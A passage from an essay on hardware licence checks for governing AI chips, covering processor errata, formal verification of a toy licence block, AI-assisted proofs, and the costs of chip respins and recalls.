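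The GhostWrite flaw is in the processor's vector extension, a set of instructions that work on many numbers at once. The researchers who found it, at Germany's CISPA research centre, reported it to T-Head in February 2024. In August there was still no update, and the only way to avoid the flaw was to turn the extension off. Tom's Hardware's *GhostWrite vulnerability exploits architectural bug in RISC-V CPU to gain root access* reports that this disables roughly half of the processor's instructions and caused an overhead of up to 77% in the researchers' tests.

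AI chips are built mainly to do arithmetic on many numbers at once. If a flaw in the arithmetic circuits defeated a licence check, turning those circuits off would make the chip nearly useless to the customer. An owner who wanted to evade the rule would also leave them on.

Michely adds that the processor's performance counters do not register GhostWrite's activity. This is worse for governance than a meter that counts wrongly. A regulator might hope to catch misuse by comparing a chip's meter with its other records, but here the flaw that broke the protection also kept its own use out of the records.

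The CISPA team found two more flaws, in T-Head's C906 and C908 processors, that let an ordinary program stop the whole processor. Turning off the vector extension avoids the flaw in the C908, but the team found no workable remedy for the C906. With such a flaw, any program on the chip could make a governance mechanism fail closed.

### Why rarity gives little protection

The CISPA researchers found GhostWrite by running the same instructions on five RISC-V processors and examining every case where one gave a different result from the others. This method required only a way to generate many test cases and a way to recognise an odd result. They didn't need to know how the processors worked inside or guess which instruction was faulty.

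Chipmakers often judge an erratum's importance by how rarely customers will encounter it, as Intel did when it estimated one wrong division every 27,000 years. This measure is misleading for a defect that lets someone break a rule, because an attacker can find the defect much sooner than honest users would notice it.

Suppose a licence check goes wrong once in 9 billion tries, the rate at which the flawed Pentium failed on random numbers. If a million chips each check one licence a day, the failure will occur about once in 25 years across all of them. Petrie imagines an attacker with 10,000 chips. If each chip tries one new combination of licence and timing every second, the attacker will find the failure after about ten days on average, and can then record and reuse the combination that caused it.

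Most successful searchers follow clues, whereas the ten-day figure assumes that the attacker searches blindly. Tim Coe worked out the Pentium's worst division from a pattern in its errors. Roche learned how Infineon's code worked by studying a similar chip in an older, more open product before turning to the YubiKey. An attacker looking for errata would start with changes of power state, because they are among the most common triggers in *RemembERR*.

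Some rare failures are harder for an attacker to use because they depend on conditions that nobody can control precisely, such as small differences between individual transistors. An attacker may see such a failure once and be unable to repeat it, or may be able to repeat it on only one chip. Petrie's design relies partly on this difficulty.

The other kind is too rare for any search to find. A forger who has to guess a particular 128-bit number faces more than 10³⁸ possibilities. At one try a second on each of 10,000 chips, trying them all would take more than 10³⁴ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. All cryptography depends on this kind of rarity. It protects a licence check extremely well, as long as the forger has no better method than guessing.

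### A correct check that stops being secure

A signature is hard to forge because nobody knows a fast way to solve the mathematical problem behind it. Every chip contains the regulator's public key, from which the private key could be calculated, but any known method would take too long. Anyone who found a fast method could sign unlimited licences, and the chips would accept them. The circuit would still match its specification, so checking the design before manufacture would not have revealed the problem.

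On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. According to their joint statement, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed." The companies said that the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer methods meant to resist attack by future quantum computers. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to these standards over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

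Neither the companies nor the US government has said which methods are affected. They also haven't said whether the findings break those methods completely or only weaken some of the assumptions behind them (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). So it is too early to say that a licence check built with today's common signatures would be insecure. But anyone who had to choose a signature method for a permanent circuit this month would lack information that could be decisive.

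The newer standards also carry some risk. In November, Anthropic had shared separate results about structured lattices, the mathematical objects behind two of the new standards: ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. A group of cryptographers examined the results in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The results describe a new attack that needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has. Against the current standards, it would take vastly more computation than the best attacks already known.

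The group's concern is long-term. The attack suggests that making these methods larger adds much less protection against quantum computers than people had thought, and the group expects others to improve the attack soon. It is not yet clear whether those improvements will threaten the standards in practice. NIST (2026), the US agency that publishes the standards, assessed the same results, remains confident in the standards and urged organisations to switch to them faster.

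The cryptographers recommended designing systems so that their owners can quickly replace one method with another. Most websites and companies can do this with some effort, but a hardwired licence check can't be replaced once the chip is made. Even in a block with updatable firmware, a new method can require new hardware. Caliptra 2.0, for example, added the ability to check firmware signed with ML-DSA, but its firmware is compatible only with the 2.0 circuit design and ROM. Companies that built an earlier version into their chips need new silicon to get this feature.

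Two other recommendations would work in a fixed circuit. The first is to choose the highest security level the design can support, which conflicts with keeping the block small. An ML-DSA public key at the highest level has 20,736 bits. Storing it with one transistor per bit would use about half of the 40,000 transistors that Petrie allows for a block, not counting the logic that checks signatures. A block could instead store a short fingerprint of the key and receive the full key with each licence, but this would make the check more complicated.

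The second option is to combine methods that rely on different mathematics. A block could require two signatures on every licence, so that a forger would have to break both methods. One signature could perhaps use ML-DSA and the other LMS, an older method that Caliptra also supports and that depends only on scrambling data in a way nobody can reverse. The YubiKey flaws suggest that a second method is worth having in a device nobody can update. When Infineon's ECDSA code turned out to be flawed, Yubico could advise some users to sign with RSA instead. The earlier flaw had affected RSA.

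However, the block must require both signatures. If it accepted either one, as a YubiKey effectively does when its user picks a method, an owner could choose whichever was broken. The drawback, as with Petrie's mix of block designs, is that the chip becomes more likely to fail closed.

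## What checking before manufacture can and cannot rule out

Every choice in a fixed licence block, such as whether it requires both signatures or accepts either one, has to be right at tapeout. Before then, engineers can run the design on chosen inputs in simulation or emulation, which can reveal mistakes but can't show that none remain. They can also use formal verification, which includes equivalence checking, model checking and theorem proving. It covers every possible input, but it checks only the properties that engineers specify, and only in a mathematical model of the circuit.

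### Running the design before the chip exists

A simulator works out the value of every signal in the RTL, one clock cycle at a time, which is very slow. Bentley, in *Validating the Intel Pentium 4 Microprocessor*, reports that Intel's Pentium III computers simulated the whole Pentium 4 at only 3 to 5 cycles a second. By tapeout in December 1999, Intel had simulated 238 billion cycles on several thousand machines. A 1 GHz processor would get through that many in about four minutes. (Bentley writes two minutes, but the cycle count gives four.)

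Simulation cannot cover every input. A single instruction that combines two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, as Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues point out in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*. Engineers therefore list the situations that seem important and measure coverage, the share of them that the tests reach. For the Pentium 4, Intel tracked about 2.5 million conditions inside individual units and reached almost 90% of them. It also tracked 250,000 conditions involving more than one unit and reached 75%.

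Even a large set of tests can leave most of a design untested. Intel wrote more than 12,000 programs to test the Pentium 4's instructions, and was surprised to find that they exercised less than 10% of the paths through the microcode. Because the simulation ran at only 3 cycles a second, the test writers had arranged memory to avoid slow operations such as recovering from a missing page. When they changed the tests to include those operations, they found several bugs. Someone testing a licence check might similarly use long allowances to save time, and so rarely test what happens when one runs out.

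Emulation runs the design on reprogrammable chips. *ISAAC* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write tests and spread them over several such chips. The chips ran up to 17,536 times as fast as software simulation. The tests found several unknown bugs in a processor that had already been through multiple successful tapeouts.

### Proving a rule about the licence check

"No computation without a valid licence" sounds precise, but a computer can't check it until someone defines each word in terms of the circuit. Consider a toy version of the check that stores only three things:

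- its mode, which is halted, running or asleep
- a meter showing the remaining allowance, from 0 to 15 cycles
- the number of the last licence used, from 0 to 7

The toy chip has three modes (halted, running and asleep), 16 meter readings and 8 licence numbers, which gives 3 × 16 × 8 = 384 possible states. It starts halted, with the meter and licence number at 0. A valid licence sets it running and puts 1 to 15 cycles on the meter. The signature check is a single yes-or-no signal, which keeps the model small. Each cycle of computation lowers the meter by 1, and the chip halts when the meter reaches 0. A running chip can also go to sleep, and it returns to running when it wakes. Part of the rule is that the meter is above 0 whenever the chip is running.

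Suppose the engineers have made a mistake, so that when a sleep request arrives in the same cycle that uses up the allowance, the chip goes to sleep instead of halting.

| Cycle | What happens | Mode afterwards | Meter afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The owner presents a valid licence for 1 cycle | Running | 1 |
| 2 | The chip computes, and a sleep request arrives | Asleep | 0 |
| 3 | The chip wakes | Running | 0 |
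| 4 | The chip computes again | Running | 15 |

The chip breaks the rule at the end of cycle 3 by running with an empty meter. In cycle 4 it subtracts 1 from 0, and because the meter's four binary digits can't represent −1, the meter wraps round to 15. If a real chip had the same fault and a meter with 64 binary digits, its owner could compute for more than 580 years at a billion cycles a second.

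Random tests that resembled ordinary use would probably miss this fault. Suppose each test licence lasts a billion cycles, and a sleep request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of arriving in any cycle. All the cycles Intel simulated for the Pentium 4 would use up only 238 such licences, with about a 2% chance that a sleep request would coincide with the end of one. Emulation, with 17,536 times as many cycles, would trigger the fault about 400 times. A tester who used licences of only a few cycles would find it almost immediately, but would need a reason to try licences that short.

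A model checker follows every possible input from the starting state, and from each new state it reaches, until it finds no more new states, so nobody has to guess where to look. The faulty design can reach 232 of the 384 states, and 7 of those break the rule, one for each licence number from 1 to 7. The checker then reports a counterexample, which is a route to one of the bad states. The shortest counterexample here is the first three rows of the table.

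If the meter and the licence number each had 64 binary digits, there would be about 10³⁹ states, far too many to visit one at a time, so provers use formulas that describe many states at once. One common method, bounded model checking, searches only to a fixed depth (*Veri-Sure*, 2026). A search of three cycles is enough to find the sleep fault. But if the engineers added an assumption that every licence grants at least a million cycles, the shortest counterexample would be more than a million cycles long, and a bounded search would probably stop well before reaching it.

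Proof by induction has no such limit. Suppose the engineers correct the design so that halting takes priority over sleeping. They then have to show that the chip obeys the rule at the start, and that no single cycle can take it from a state that obeys the rule to one that breaks it. The first part is easy to show because the chip starts halted. The second part fails, even though the design is now correct, because a sleeping chip with an empty meter obeys the rule while it isn't running but would break it on waking.

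The engineers also have to prove that the corrected chip can never enter that state. They can do this by strengthening the rule: whenever the chip is running *or asleep*, its meter is above 0. Both parts of the proof then succeed, whatever the size of the meter. Engineers call a strengthened rule like this an inductive invariant.

Even then, the proof would not expose the mistake that lets an owner reuse licence 7, because the chip fills its meter each time it accepts the licence. The engineers need a second rule, that each accepted licence has a higher number than the one before. A chip that never started would satisfy both rules, so they also need a third, that a halted chip starts when it receives a valid licence. If they omit a rule, every proof can succeed while the design still contains the mistake that rule would have exposed.

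### Comparing versions and proving arithmetic

Equivalence checking tries to prove that two versions of a design, such as the RTL and the logic gates that software has made from it, will always produce the same outputs when given the same inputs. The simpler form requires every storage element in one version to have a partner in the other, as Paruthi explains in *Large-scale Application of Formal Verification*. A more demanding form, sequential equivalence checking, compares only the inputs and outputs over time, so engineers can use it after moving storage elements or adding power-saving circuits.

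Seger (2015) reports in *Formal Hardware Verification* that Intel put every design through equivalence checking before tapeout, using tools that were easy enough for any design engineer. Equivalence checking protects strongly against errors that arise between the RTL and the layout, but it would not catch the sleep fault, because both the RTL and the layout would contain it.

In theorem proving, people write a mathematical argument and a computer checks every step, which avoids the danger Pratt described in hand-checked proofs. It takes more expert work than model checking, but it can handle arithmetic too complex for automatic methods. Intel proved its division circuits correct by breaking each division into smaller steps. Seger adds that theorem proving can improve the specification, because engineers can state what a floating-point circuit should do in the mathematics of the published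 IEEE standard. A specification written this way is less likely to repeat a designer's mistake than one based on the circuit.

### What proofs found at Intel and IBM

According to Kaivola and colleagues, Intel made its first concerted effort to prove floating-point circuits correct on the Pentium Pro. The Pentium 4 was the first Intel project of its kind to use formal verification on a large scale. Proving the whole design correct was far beyond the tools of the time, so Intel chose the floating-point units and the instruction-decoding logic, because mistakes in both had previously reached released chips.

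Before tapeout, Intel recorded 7,855 logic bugs in the Pentium 4. Tests exposed 5,809 of them, and engineers found another 1,554 by reading the code. Formal verification, using more than 10,000 proofs, found just over 100, and Bentley believed that Intel's other checks before manufacture would have missed about 20 of those bugs.

One of the 20 made the chip round some multiplications incorrectly. Bentley estimated that random numbers would trigger it about once in 5 × 10²⁰ tries, making it more than 50 billion times rarer than the division bug of 1994. No practical amount of simulation or emulation with random numbers would have found it. Bentley thought this bug, or a similar one affecting addition, could have led to another recall.

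Twenty bugs out of 7,855 is a small number for so many proofs, but they could be the most important ones for a governance mechanism. The multiplication bug followed a fairly simple pattern, so, like the division bug, it would have been easy to trigger on purpose.

For the Core i7, Intel made proof the main method of checking the execution cluster, the part of the processor that carries out more than 2,700 kinds of microinstruction. Engineers ran basic tests early in the project and a moderate number of stress tests, but dropped coverage-driven testing of the cluster entirely. The formal work took about 20 person-years, with five to eight people working at a time, which Kaivola and colleagues describe as similar to a normal testing team or perhaps slightly larger. Their main inductive invariant had about 800 parts, largely because the cluster switches off parts of its clock to save power.

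Three bugs escaped into the first silicon, fewer than from any other cluster, and Intel corrected them before the chip reached production quality. The proofs missed two more that engineers caught by simulating the full chip. Three of the five were due to incorrect specifications and two were in parts of the design where the formal work was unfinished, so none resulted from a failure in the proof method itself.

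This is good evidence that proof can replace most testing for a suitable part of a chip. It doesn't show that proof would have worked better than testing everywhere, because Kaivola and colleagues give no bug counts for the other clusters, and most execution units are self-contained pipelines that suit their method. Intel also had years of earlier proofs to reuse. By 2015, Seger was describing complete proofs of more than 3,000 micro-operations as routine, but he also warned that designs were growing faster than the tools' capacity.

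IBM used formal methods in every area of its eight-core POWER7 processor and found hundreds of bugs, many of which Paruthi says would have been extremely difficult to find by traditional methods. When a manufactured chip failed, IBM's engineers also used formal methods to recreate the failure in a model of the block responsible and to prove that their correction worked. Such a proof would be valuable for a licence check that needed a respin, because the corrected circuit could not be changed after manufacture either.

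### Tests and proofs written by AI

Most teams that check chip designs now use AI, but few use it throughout their work. In the 2026 industry survey, 82.8% of 604 participants had moved beyond trials, while 9.0% described AI as broadly integrated, according to Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification*. The main uses were finding the causes of failures, writing tests and analysing coverage. The survey counted older machine-learning methods as well as language models, so the 82.8% figure overstates how many teams have adopted the newest tools.

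Researchers have also connected language models to provers. In *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification* (2026), a language model writes rules from the specification and a conventional prover checks the design against them. If the prover finds a counterexample, the language model uses it to correct the RTL, and the cycle repeats until the proof succeeds or the system runs out of attempts. Such a system could use the table above to correct the sleep fault. *Automated Multi-Line Bug Repair Using Model Checker Aided LLMs* (2026) applies a similar method to bugs in a complex RISC-V processor, including some that require changes to several lines.

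A successful proof from such a system is only as useful as the rules the language model wrote. *AssertLLM2* (2026) warns that earlier benchmarks overestimated how good these rules were because they gave the model RTL already known to be correct, so the task was in effect to translate that code into rules. On a real project the RTL may be wrong. If it wrongly accepts any licence number "greater than or equal to" the last, the model could turn that line into a rule, and the prover would then confirm that the chip accepts licence 7 twice.

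The best evidence that proofs are starting to take less work comes from software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Earlier proofs of this kind took years of expert work. Verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel took 20 person-years, about the same as Intel's effort on the Core i7 cluster.

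Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, or roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). It also found hundreds of bugs that automated testing had missed. A computer can check proofs of that length, which people could not realistically do by hand.

Some of this progress should help with hardware. Finding invariants was one of the two hardest tasks for Kaivola and colleagues, who called it "something of a black art". If AI can find invariants for thousands of lines of machine code, it can probably find them for a small licence block, which would remove much of the expert labour.

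Writing the specification would remain difficult. Anthropic's project turned existing tests into formal statements, and the main property, that a program doesn't crash, makes sense for almost any software. A new licence check has no existing tests that define what it should do. Its parts also operate at the same time, while the library tests ran one instruction after another. The sleep fault depends on the kind of coincidence that simultaneous operation makes possible.

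The software proofs also assume that the hardware works correctly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that they apply to particular entry points in each library, with inputs under 64 MB, in a model of a RISC-V computer running Linux. If the model is wrong, the library's developers can release a new version, but a chipmaker can't update a hardwired block.

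### What a proof of a small block leaves out

A chipmaker should be able to afford to prove every rule it can state about a licence block. Intel formally verified most of the Core i7's execution cluster before tapeout, and the RTL for a cluster usually has a few hundred thousand lines. A licence block would be far smaller. It is harder to make sure that the rules are right and that the block will behave in a real chip as it does in the model.

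One of the Core i7 escapes occurred because the specification was too loose. The processor wrongly signalled an event when it passed negative infinity directly to a particular operation. The formal specification treated that signal as a "don't-care", which allowed the circuit to set it either way, so the proof succeeded. In another case, the engineers had copied parts of both the RTL and the specification from an earlier project, and both lacked a change that the new processor needed. The two matched, so the proof could not reveal the error.

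Either mistake could happen in a licence check. If engineers define "licence number" as the value on the chip's eight wires, they could prove that the chip accepts every higher number, even though it would reject licence 256, which appears on those wires as 0. To catch the mistake, they would have to define the licence number as the number the regulator signed. A specification can also leave out an entire kind of behaviour, such as the timing that leaked the key from Infineon's ECDSA code.

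Mathematicians have had similar problems with AI-written proofs. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that in about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI, the computer had checked a proof of a different statement from the theorem claimed in the accompanying paper. Palina Tolmach and Natalie Klaus of Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes choosing the right specification, model and assumptions.

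When engineers prove a block correct, they usually assume it will receive only certain signals. They assume, for example, that the rest of the chip won't send it a wake signal and a sleep request together. To test such assumptions, Intel turned each one into an automatic check and ran it during simulations of the whole Core i7. This led to many corrections, so some of the assumptions behind the early proofs had been wrong or too restrictive. IBM also tested the assumptions behind its proofs. But simulation covers only minutes of a real chip's operation, so a proof could still depend on an assumption that fails very rarely.

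The assumptions can also become false after the proof is finished. Paruthi notes that the connections between blocks keep changing during a project and are often poorly documented. On the Pentium 4, 9.3% of the bugs whose causes Intel studied arose because an engineer changed the design without considering every part the change affected. Intel therefore reran its proofs as the design changed. A chipmaker would need to do the same for a licence block, and finish before tapeout. Two of the five bugs the Core i7 proofs missed were in logic the engineers had not yet verified.

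Mistakes can also appear when engineers connect correct parts, as Siemens warns. In the third Core i7 escape, the execution cluster followed its agreed protocol with the memory cluster exactly, but the protocol produced the wrong type of error message. Proving that the cluster followed the protocol could not have revealed this mistake. For a licence block, the mistake could be as simple as a wire that connects its "stop" signal to the wrong circuit, or a debugging feature that overrides the signal.

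The usual models of digital circuits represent each signal as 0 or 1. A real signal is a voltage, which depends on temperature, power supply and neighbouring wires. Kaivola and colleagues call testing the finished chip the "ultimate reality check" because engineers can't model all of these effects accurately. The RP2350's fuse circuitry could misbehave when its power was interrupted. A proof that assumed a steady supply would not have covered such conditions, which an attacker can create deliberately.

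### How much a narrow specification helps

Supporters of a small hardwired block can reply that most of these gaps are smaller when the specification is smaller. Kaivola and colleagues had to specify more than 2,700 microinstructions, working from two volumes of informal documentation and very little documentation for some internal operations. The three rules for the toy licence check fit in a few sentences, so engineers, regulators and outside critics could read them and look for anything missing. A block with few connections to the rest of the chip also needs fewer assumptions.

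This reply is strong for the meter, the licence number and the logic that starts and stops the chip, but weaker for the signature check, which the toy reduced to one yes-or-no signal. The signature check has a narrow specification that comes from a published standard, but proving that a circuit meets it is hard because ECDSA and RSA signatures rely on multiplying numbers that are hundreds or thousands of bits long. In 2010 Paruthi listed this kind of wide arithmetic, as used in cryptography circuits, among the challenges that IBM's tools had yet to meet, and suggested combining model checking with theorem proving. AI-written proofs could be especially useful here.

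Engineers may be able to prove that a block's "run" signal stays off unless its meter is above 0. But the rule that matters to the regulator, "no computation without a valid licence", also requires that the chip can't compute while that signal is off. This depends on everything the signal is supposed to control, including circuits outside the block. Sun and colleagues say that formal methods work only on single units or selected parts of a system, and can't cover an entire processor on their own.

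Petrie's design makes checking easier by giving each block a simple task, such as controlling one switch. Engineers could prove separately that each switch stays off without a licence. They would still need to show that the chip can't do useful work with some or all of its switches off. They could test this on the first chips manufactured by withholding licences and trying to make the chips compute, but the result would cover only the programs and settings they tried.

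## What respins and recalls cost

If the first manufactured chips run without a licence when engineers test them, the company can still correct the design before selling any. It has to pay for new masks and wait several months for new chips. When customers are eager to buy, the wait usually costs far more than the masks. A mistake found after sale costs even more, because the company also has to find the flawed chips and persuade their owners to give them up.

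### What new masks cost

Mask prices rise steeply from one manufacturing generation to the next. Generations have names such as 28 nm and 3 nm, and a smaller number means more tightly packed transistors. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* (2022) puts the price of a mask set at hundreds of thousands of dollars for 90 nm to 45 nm, over $1 million at 28 nm, over $10 million at 7 nm and around $40 million at 3 nm.

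The 3 nm figure was a forecast, but it is consistent with a later Reuters report about OpenAI's first chip. OpenAI planned to have the chip made at 3 nm by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips. Capital Brief's *OpenAI finalising first custom chip design, says Reuters* puts the cost of sending such a design for manufacture at tens of millions of dollars. The figure for 2 nm, TSMC's newest generation, is probably higher, but it is uncertain because TSMC does not publish its mask prices.

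These prices matter most for chips that sell in small numbers. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*, a panel discussion from 2026, the lithographer Harry Levinson gives the example of new electronics for the B-2 bomber. The United States has only 19 of these aircraft, so the mask cost would be divided among few chips. Another panellist, Germain Fenger of Synopsys, says the cost matters less for the most advanced high-performance chips. A $40 million mask set adds $40 per chip when spread over a million AI chips.

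A mechanism on a separate chip could be cheaper to correct. FlexHEG puts most of its rules in a second processor beside the AI chip. If a 28 nm processor were fast enough, a respin might need little more than $1 million of masks and would not change the AI chip's design. Petrie's security blocks are part of the AI chip, so any change to them requires paying for new AI chip masks.

### Moving a wire or adding transistors

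A respin doesn't always need a full mask set. Commenters on the SemiAnalysis article, several of whom appear to be chip engineers, disagree about how much of the price recurs. One says most respins change only a few masks, because designers leave some slack for local repairs. Another says "respin" usually means changing the transistors and most of the lower wiring, which is so fine at advanced generations that the cost approaches that of a new set. Both views could be right for different mistakes.

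Two of the licence-check mistakes described earlier would probably need different kinds of respin. The check that accepts licence 7 twice compares two numbers. In a simple comparison circuit, the difference between "greater than" and "greater than or equal to" can depend only on whether one input is connected to a 1 or a 0. Engineers might fix that mistake by moving a wire, which requires new masks only for the metal layers.

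The eight-wire licence number would be harder to correct. Widening it to 64 bits takes 56 more storage elements everywhere the chip stores it, or 560,000 more if each of 10,000 blocks keeps its own copy. Designers scatter spare gates across a chip for repairs, but far fewer than that, so this correction would need new transistors and perhaps a whole new mask set.

### How long a respin takes

Preparing a mask set for the most advanced generations typically takes two to three months, according to *ZettaLith* (2025), a design study for an AI chip. Most of that time is spent on calculation and checking. One of the SemiAnalysis commenters says that the fastest machines write a mask in about 12 hours and that a 5 nm design needs roughly 65 masks. At that rate, one machine could write the set in about a month, and mask makers have several machines.

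The factory then builds the chip layer by layer. Going from tapeout to a finished chip usually takes about six months, unless the customer pays substantially more for speed, according to OODAloop's *OpenAI set to finalize first custom chip design this year*.

Changing only the metal layers, which form the chip's wiring, is faster than changing the transistors too. Factories often hold back some wafers, the silicon discs on which they make chips, after finishing the transistors but before adding the wiring. If engineers can fix the mistake by changing the wiring alone, the factory can finish those wafers with the new masks instead of starting again from bare silicon.

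A chip may need more than one respin. SemiAnalysis counted six revisions of Intel's Ice Lake server processor before it shipped. Its successor, Sapphire Rapids, first ran in June 2020 and had gone through 12 steppings by mid-2022, but still wasn't ready to sell in volume. SemiAnalysis thinks Intel sells enough chips to absorb the cost of the masks easily, but that the delays badly hurt its ability to compete.

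A rough calculation shows why the delay matters more. Suppose a new AI chip would bring in $5 billion in its first quarter on sale, and the company would keep 75% of that, or $3.75 billion, after production costs. If a respin delays this income by three months and the company values money at 10% a year, the delay costs 2.5% of $3.75 billion, or about $94 million. That is more than twice the price of a 3 nm mask set, even if every customer waits. If the customers buy a competitor's chip instead, the company loses the whole $3.75 billion.

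### Blackwell, Rubin and Braga

Nvidia had to change the masks for Blackwell, its main AI chip of 2024, just before mass production. *Nvidia’s upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more* (Wong, 2024) relayed a report by the news site The Information that design flaws would delay the chips and that customers including Meta, Google and Microsoft might have to wait.

Later that month, Nvidia acknowledged a mask change "to improve production yield", as Fortune (2024) reported. Yield is the share of manufactured chips that work. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that the change was complete and that the design had needed no functional changes, according to CRN's *Nvidia*. The problem was therefore that the factory was producing too few working Blackwell chips. Those that worked met their specification, so this was not an erratum.

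It is hard to say exactly how late Blackwell was. According to Quartz, Huang had told investors in the spring that it would start shipping in the second quarter of Nvidia's financial year, and the new plan was to increase production from the fourth quarter. But customers did receive samples in the second quarter, according to a written statement from Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, quoted by Fierce Sensors. Fortune treated the fourth quarter as the late end of a range that Nvidia had already announced.

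In the quarter when Nvidia changed the Blackwell mask, it set aside $908 million for surplus stock and purchase commitments, mainly because of low-yielding Blackwell material. That is more than 20 times the estimated price of a 3 nm mask set, and Blackwell was made on an older process with cheaper masks.

Nvidia's sales hardly suffered, because customers kept buying its older Hopper chips. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2024), a filing with the US securities regulator, shows record data-centre revenue of $26.3 billion for the quarter, up 16% from the previous quarter. At that rate, Nvidia took in enough revenue to cover a $40 million mask set about every three hours. By early 2026, its quarterly data-centre revenue had risen to $75.2 billion, enough to cover one about every 70 minutes.

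If a company delays its first chip with a licence check to correct a flaw in the check, any older chips it sells in the meantime will lack the check. A regulator who insists on a respin could therefore end up with more uncontrolled chips than one who accepts a minor flaw.

Reports of trouble with later AI chips are less certain. In August 2025, TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Denies Rubin Delay as AMD MI450 Spurs Redesign Speculation* (2025) described a warning from Fubon Research about Rubin, the successor to Blackwell. Fubon said that Nvidia had sent Rubin for manufacture in June and would send a redesigned version in the autumn to compete with a chip from AMD. Nvidia denied any delay. In January, Huang said that all six chips in the Rubin generation were back from the factories and on schedule, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Rubin Chips Are on Track, Demand Is Strong* (2026).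 A small delay did follow, but analysts cited by Lapedus in *Foundryecosystem Report* attributed it to the approval of the memory chips that go with Rubin.

Microsoft's delay is more relevant to governance, although it happened before manufacture. Its Braga chip slipped by at least six months, from 2025 to 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft's next-gen AI chip production delayed to 2026, The Information reports* (2025). TechSpot reported that one cause was a late request from OpenAI for new features, which made the design unstable in simulation. The team was also short of staff. The chip, now called Maia 200, was reaching Microsoft's data centres by January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s Latest AI Chip to Reduce Reliance on Nvidia* (2026). A regulator who changed the wording of a licensing rule late in a project would also be asking for a late design change.

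Sums this large give companies a strong reason to launch on time. They will delay a chip that customers would reject, but customers have no reason to reject one whose licence check fails open. To get such a mistake corrected before sale, a regulator would need the right to see the test results and the power to stop the launch.

### Cougar Point: a flaw that a respin introduced

Sarangi and colleagues warn that a respin can introduce new errors, and this happened in one of Intel's most expensive mistakes. In January 2011, Intel stopped shipping Cougar Point, a companion chip that connected its newest processors to disk drives and other equipment. *The Source of Intel's Cougar Point SATA Bug* (Shimpi, 2011), which draws on a conversation with an Intel vice-president, reports that early steppings of the chip were sound and that the flaw first appeared in the B stepping, the only one Intel had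 sold.

The problem was a single transistor in the circuit that set the timing for four of the chip's six disk connections. Intel had applied too high a voltage to it, so it leaked current, and the leak could grow until the connections failed. The transistor was left over from an earlier design and no longer did anything useful, so Intel could correct the chip by cutting off power to the transistor, which needed new masks only for the metal layers. The mistake was in the electrical design, not the logic. Every chip had it, but Intel expected only about 5% of computers to fail within three years.

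Cougar Point had passed Intel's checks. Computer makers found the flaw through harsher tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Identifies Cougar Point Chipset Error, Halts Shipments*. Running the chip hot and at high voltage imitates years of use in a short time. A logic mistake depends on a particular combination of inputs rather than wear, so engineers have no similar way to find it faster.

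ITPro's *Sandy Bridge chipset flaw costs Intel* reported that Intel expected to spend $700 million on repairs and replacements, and expected first-quarter revenue to fall by $300 million while it switched to the corrected chip. Intel's announcement, which iClarified reproduced, forecast no significant loss of revenue over the full year, so Intel apparently expected to recover most of the $300 million in later quarters. Its 2010 annual report confirmed that it had recorded charges for the flaw in the last quarter of that year.

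The Register (2011) thought the flaw less serious than the Pentium's division bug, but Intel's estimate of $700 million was well above the $475 million it had set aside for that bug in 1994. Shimpi divided the $700 million by about 8 million chips shipped and got $87.50 each, nearly the price of a motherboard. Most of the money was for shipping and labour, because the chip was cheap but soldered in place.

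Intel also had to plan for many more chips than would ever fail, because nobody could tell in advance which ones would. If 5% of the 8 million failed, those 400,000 chips would cost only $35 million at $87.50 each. Some owners could avoid the problem without a repair, because many laptops used only the two connections that the flaw did not affect.

Intel planned to deliver corrected chips by the end of February, four weeks after it announced the flaw. That schedule was much faster than a typical respin because engineers understood the cause and could fix it in the wiring. Shimpi expected motherboard makers to need until at least March to put the new chips into finished products.

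### Chips that wore out early

Three other cases show how makers respond when chips fail gradually.

- **Nvidia, 2008.** Some of Nvidia's laptop graphics chips failed unusually often because of a weak combination of chip and packaging materials. Nvidia recorded a charge of $196 million that summer and further charges over the next two years. It also offered software that started the cooling fan sooner, which reduced the strain on the materials but could not repair chips that had already failed.
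- **Intel's Atom C2000, 2017.** A timing signal in this small server processor could stop after long use, and the machine would then no longer start. Intel identified a change to the surrounding circuit board that avoided the failure, and later sold a corrected stepping. Cisco warned that a timing component in some of its network equipment would fail more often after about 18 months, and offered replacements to customers with a warranty or service contract. The trade press traced that component to Intel's chip.
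- **Intel's desktop processors, 2024.** Many of Intel's 13th- and 14th-generation Core processors became unstable because excessive voltage aged one of their timing circuits. Intel's own microcode was partly to blame, since it sometimes requested too much voltage. Intel corrected the microcode, extended the warranty by two years and replaced processors that had already suffered damage.

None of these chips had a design mistake that made it compute wrong answers, so the cases don't show how often logic mistakes lead to recalls. They do show what makers can do about chips that customers already have. In all three cases, the maker could wait for individual chips to fail and deal with each one then, which spread the cost over several years and meant it didn't have to pay for chips that never failed.

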